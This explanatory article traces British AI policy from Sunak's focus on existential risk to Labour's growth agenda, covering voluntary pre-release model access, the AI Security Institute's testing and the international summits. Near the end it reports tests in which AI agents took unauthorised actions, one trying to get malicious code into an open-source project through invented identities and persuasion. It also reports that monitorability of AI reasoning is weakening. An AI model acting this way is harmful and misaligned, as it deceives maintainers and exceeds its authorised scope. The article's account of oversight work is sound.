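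But Martin was defending the summit more than its concern with extinction, which he thought was a remote threat. He warned that governments had once worried, in good faith, about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid less attention to the flawed software behind everyday data theft. Overstating existential risk could cause the same mistake. The comparison shows how concern about a hypothetical catastrophe might displace attention to existing harms. But people worried about AI expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable, so the lack of a catastrophe so far should reassure them less than it would with an ordinary cyber threat.

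In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe a more systematic form of displacement. Some effective altruists multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of future people it would prevent from living, so even a 1% chance outweighs any harm to people alive today. A government that thought like this would neglect discrimination and faulty decisions, but there is no sign that Sunak's government reasoned this way. In its own demonstrations, it gave societal harm as much prominence as loss of control.

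The strongest evidence against the claim is that ministers were already considering weaker rules on automated decisions in 2021, well before Sunak took an interest in existential risk, and that Parliament loosened the rules in 2025, under a government much less concerned with extinction. If fear of catastrophe had been the main obstacle to action on present harms, more action should have followed once the fear faded. Ministers might have responded to ChatGPT with stronger consumer or employment protections if nobody had talked to them about extinction, but no public evidence shows that they had such plans and dropped them.

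Byline Times offered another explanation, that large technology companies talk about doom to distract from their present conduct and keep out competitors. The companies' behaviour only partly fits this. Dunn quotes a former official who remembered Clegg protesting that the government's focus on safety was "putting people off AI", so at least one of the largest companies wanted less talk of danger. According to AI Now, Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and within fifteen months OpenAI was lobbying against a modest safety provision. Many companies also fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required basic documentation and review from developers of the most advanced models, and the governor vetoed it. Some executives may have been sincere about the risk and still opposed laws that would bind them. Whether or not they were sincere, the attention to existential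 risk did not give the people most worried about it the rules they wanted.

### The turn to growth under Labour

Keir Starmer's Labour government, elected in July 2024, kept some of Sunak's advisers but had different aims for AI. According to Dunn, the science minister Patrick Vallance introduced Hassabis at a cabinet meeting in November 2024, and Hassabis presented AI as a way to raise growth and make government faster. Starmer had already been talking privately with Hassabis and Clifford. Simon Case, then Britain's most senior civil servant, told Dunn that ministers had just realised how difficult their jobs were and saw AI as "the way out of this problem".

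The Tony Blair Institute estimated that AI could save the government £37 billion a year, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, later spoke of a £45 billion "jackpot". Clifford had been more cautious, saying months earlier that any savings would require painfully rebuilding parts of the state. The government nevertheless committed £2 billion to AI in its 2025 spending review, and in March 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Britain should adopt the technology faster than any other major economy.

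Hassabis and Clifford are poor evidence that the doomers' influence had been shallow all along, because The Citizens linked Clifford to DeepMind's founders and not to effective altruism, and Hassabis runs a company that sells AI. Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but he could believe both that AI was dangerous and that it would make the state more productive. Their careers as advisers show that access to ministers can outlast a change of government and of message. They also suggest that ministers took from them what suited them at the time, which was a role on the world stage for Sunak and a source of money for Starmer.

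The safety specialists also kept their access. Jade Leung, who had led work on governing advanced AI at OpenAI, joined the taskforce in October 2023. Under Labour, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* names Leung as both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. The institute survived too, although ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The people who built it had a lasting effect on what the British state can find out about AI models, but they could not keep existential risk at the centre of government policy once a new government had more pressing uses for AI.

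## What became of the promised access to AI models and of the summits?

On 12 June 2023, weeks after joining Politico, Clarke reported that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government access to their models. Sunak announced this the same day in a speech at London Tech Week. By 2026 the three companies were letting government scientists test their main models before release, but no British law required them to, and the government could not stop a release that worried it.

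### A one-sentence promise

Sunak (2023) described the agreement in a single sentence of *PM London Tech Week speech*. He said the companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, and that this would help build better evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it might go wrong).

The "or" in "early or priority access" gave the companies a lot of leeway. Early access would presumably let officials examine a model before the public could use it, while priority access might only put them ahead of other customers for a model already on sale. Sunak did not name any models, or say how long officials would have with them or what would happen if they found something dangerous.

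He also did not say how deep the access would go. An API, the interface that business customers use, lets testers send a model questions and read its answers. Testers who have the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model on their own computers, study its inner workings and try to remove its safeguards. A company can also offer something in between, such as a version with some of its safety filters switched off.

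Some of this uncertainty got lost in the coverage. The Decoder's headline, *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*, described the access as something Britain already had. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. It saw an advantage for Britain in studying the models before any law elsewhere in Europe required transparency, but warned that, without a legal framework, the companies could influence how the government approached the safety of their products.

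### From Bletchley to the first tests

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that AI companies had agreed to let governments test new models before release. This clarified that "early" meant before release, but Perrigo (2023), in the TIME report *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, called the deal "light on details". Sunak did not explain how the deal differed from the June promise, or whether governments would receive the weights or only use an API.

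He also announced that the Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described testing as a first step that would inform the rules for AI. Officials could therefore defend the voluntary arrangement as temporary.

The United States went further that week with an executive order from President Joe Biden, which required companies to tell the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Britain's voluntary arrangement outlasted the order, although a statute would have been harder to undo.

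The British promise looked weak by April 2024, when Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test their models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Clarke's colleagues wrote that story, and Vincent Manancourt wrote Politico's December 2024 history of the institute. Clarke's own publicly available reporting on the promise ends in June 2023.

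Access improved over the rest of 2024. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it in June. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American AI Safety Institute on access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

When ministers renamed the British body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Companies kept cooperating with it, and in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on voluntary work with the institute and its American counterpart to test and strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to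 improve frontier AI model security* that the institute had described developers giving it "deep system access", which suggests that by then it had more than ordinary API access.

The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That is a lot for a new public body, but the figure covers all its research, so it doesn't show how many models the institute saw before their public release.

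### Testing unreleased models in 2026

The fullest public account of the arrangement is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 8 July. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could evaluate closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether that covered all the models or only some. Narayan did not know about the first generation, but said the institute had evaluated all the core frontier models the three companies had recently produced.

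Maynard doubted that the tests were thorough enough. He said the institute could not verify that the safeguards on the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and that it had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee details of a "pretty full set of evaluations".

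They may have been talking about different things. The institute can evaluate a model but have too little time to reach firm conclusions, or it can test a version that the company changes before launch. If Maynard described the results correctly, the companies gave the institute the early access they had promised, but sometimes not enough time to make full use of it.

The institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests between 25 and 28 July, and in 10 of them AI agents took a total of 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer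 to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers cannot usually switch off such filters, so the incident is some of the best public evidence that the institute's access had become fairly deep. It also shows that deep access has risks. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access and arranging to monitor tests as they ran, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

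Pre-release testing was still going on at the end of the year. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, the AI Security Institute warned, based on its pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Companies often have one model read another's actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. An outside body that tests models from several competing companies is well placed to notice a trend like this.

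However, the institute can only warn others, sharing its findings with developers so that they can improve their safeguards, and with the security services and the National Cyber Security Centre so that they can protect important infrastructure. Maynard suggested to Narayan that Britain could not stop a model from being released, and Narayan agreed. He added that Britain could not stop very capable Chinese models either, and argued that it should prepare for the risks because it could not contain them.

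### Does access rest on law or on consent?

The government still relies on AI companies to hand over their models voluntarily. Narayan told the MPs in July that Britain had kept a "very tenuous ability" to examine models "as a result of capability, not statute", meaning that companies cooperate because the institute is good at testing. In October he told Parliament that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists, and that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

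The US government may also have some say over access. At the July hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in the preceding weeks. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It is not clear what that work involved.

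As technology secretary, Peter Kyle said Labour would make the companies' commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI. ControlAI also says that in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the growth strategy Matt Clifford wrote for Labour, the government promised to make the institute a statutory body. The government had done neither by late 2026.

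The government did seek some related powers that October. On the 19th, it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical comment piece, that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. Smith also complained that Parliament would have very little time to examine the clause.

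On Smith's reading, the clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model. This seems a poor route to pre-release access, because essential services would rarely depend on an unreleased model. A month later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. They include the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The MPs praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

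Ministers disagreed with the committee about the remedy. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason was that companies develop these models in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to them if it passed such a law.

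Some evidence supports this worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no general AI law, so something else must explain many of its delays, and the EU's figure was only four points higher despite the AI Act. A duty to submit models for testing could cause longer delays than either figure suggests, particularly if officials could also block a release. Reynolds's argument is weaker against a law that only guaranteed the access companies already give, because it would require little more of them.

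In October Narayan had promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but without a law this instruction was not binding.

### The summits after Bletchley

The main result of the Bletchley summit was a declaration signed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and by the European Union. They agreed that AI posed short-term and longer-term risks, that the developers of powerful systems were responsible for making them safe, and that governments should work together on the dangers. They did not try to set enforceable limits. Sunak also announced that Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the scientific evidence, which gave later summits a common account of the risks.

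Critics at the summit objected to the choice of participants. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, told Perrigo there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", though Kak welcomed a late decision to discuss nearer-term harms. Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML asked why most of the civil society groups in a global conversation came from Britain and America, and said even those present found the important decisions opaque. Delegates also disagreed about whether companies should release powerful models openly. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, said the summit had left too little time for the details. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and had been especially vocal about existential risk, was much happier and thought the meeting had laid the groundwork for later policy.

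The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company set its own thresholds, and no government could enforce them. Governments also committed to building AI safety institutes, and ControlAI cites that commitment when it argues for turning such institutes into regulators. Seoul probably did the most for safety of the four summits, because outsiders could at least compare a company's actions with its published framework.

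France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and public uses of AI. About 60 countries signed the final statement, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The companies' safety frameworks were due by the summit, and several companies published theirs, but the summit set no new limits on dangerous models.

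The AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary initiatives. The summit involved many more governments than Bletchley had, but gave less attention to the most dangerous models. No openly accessible page credits Clarke with covering the Seoul, Paris or New Delhi summits.

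Some British MPs now want a stronger international agreement on AI safety than the one made at Bletchley. Alongside its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to secure a global convention on AI safety and security.
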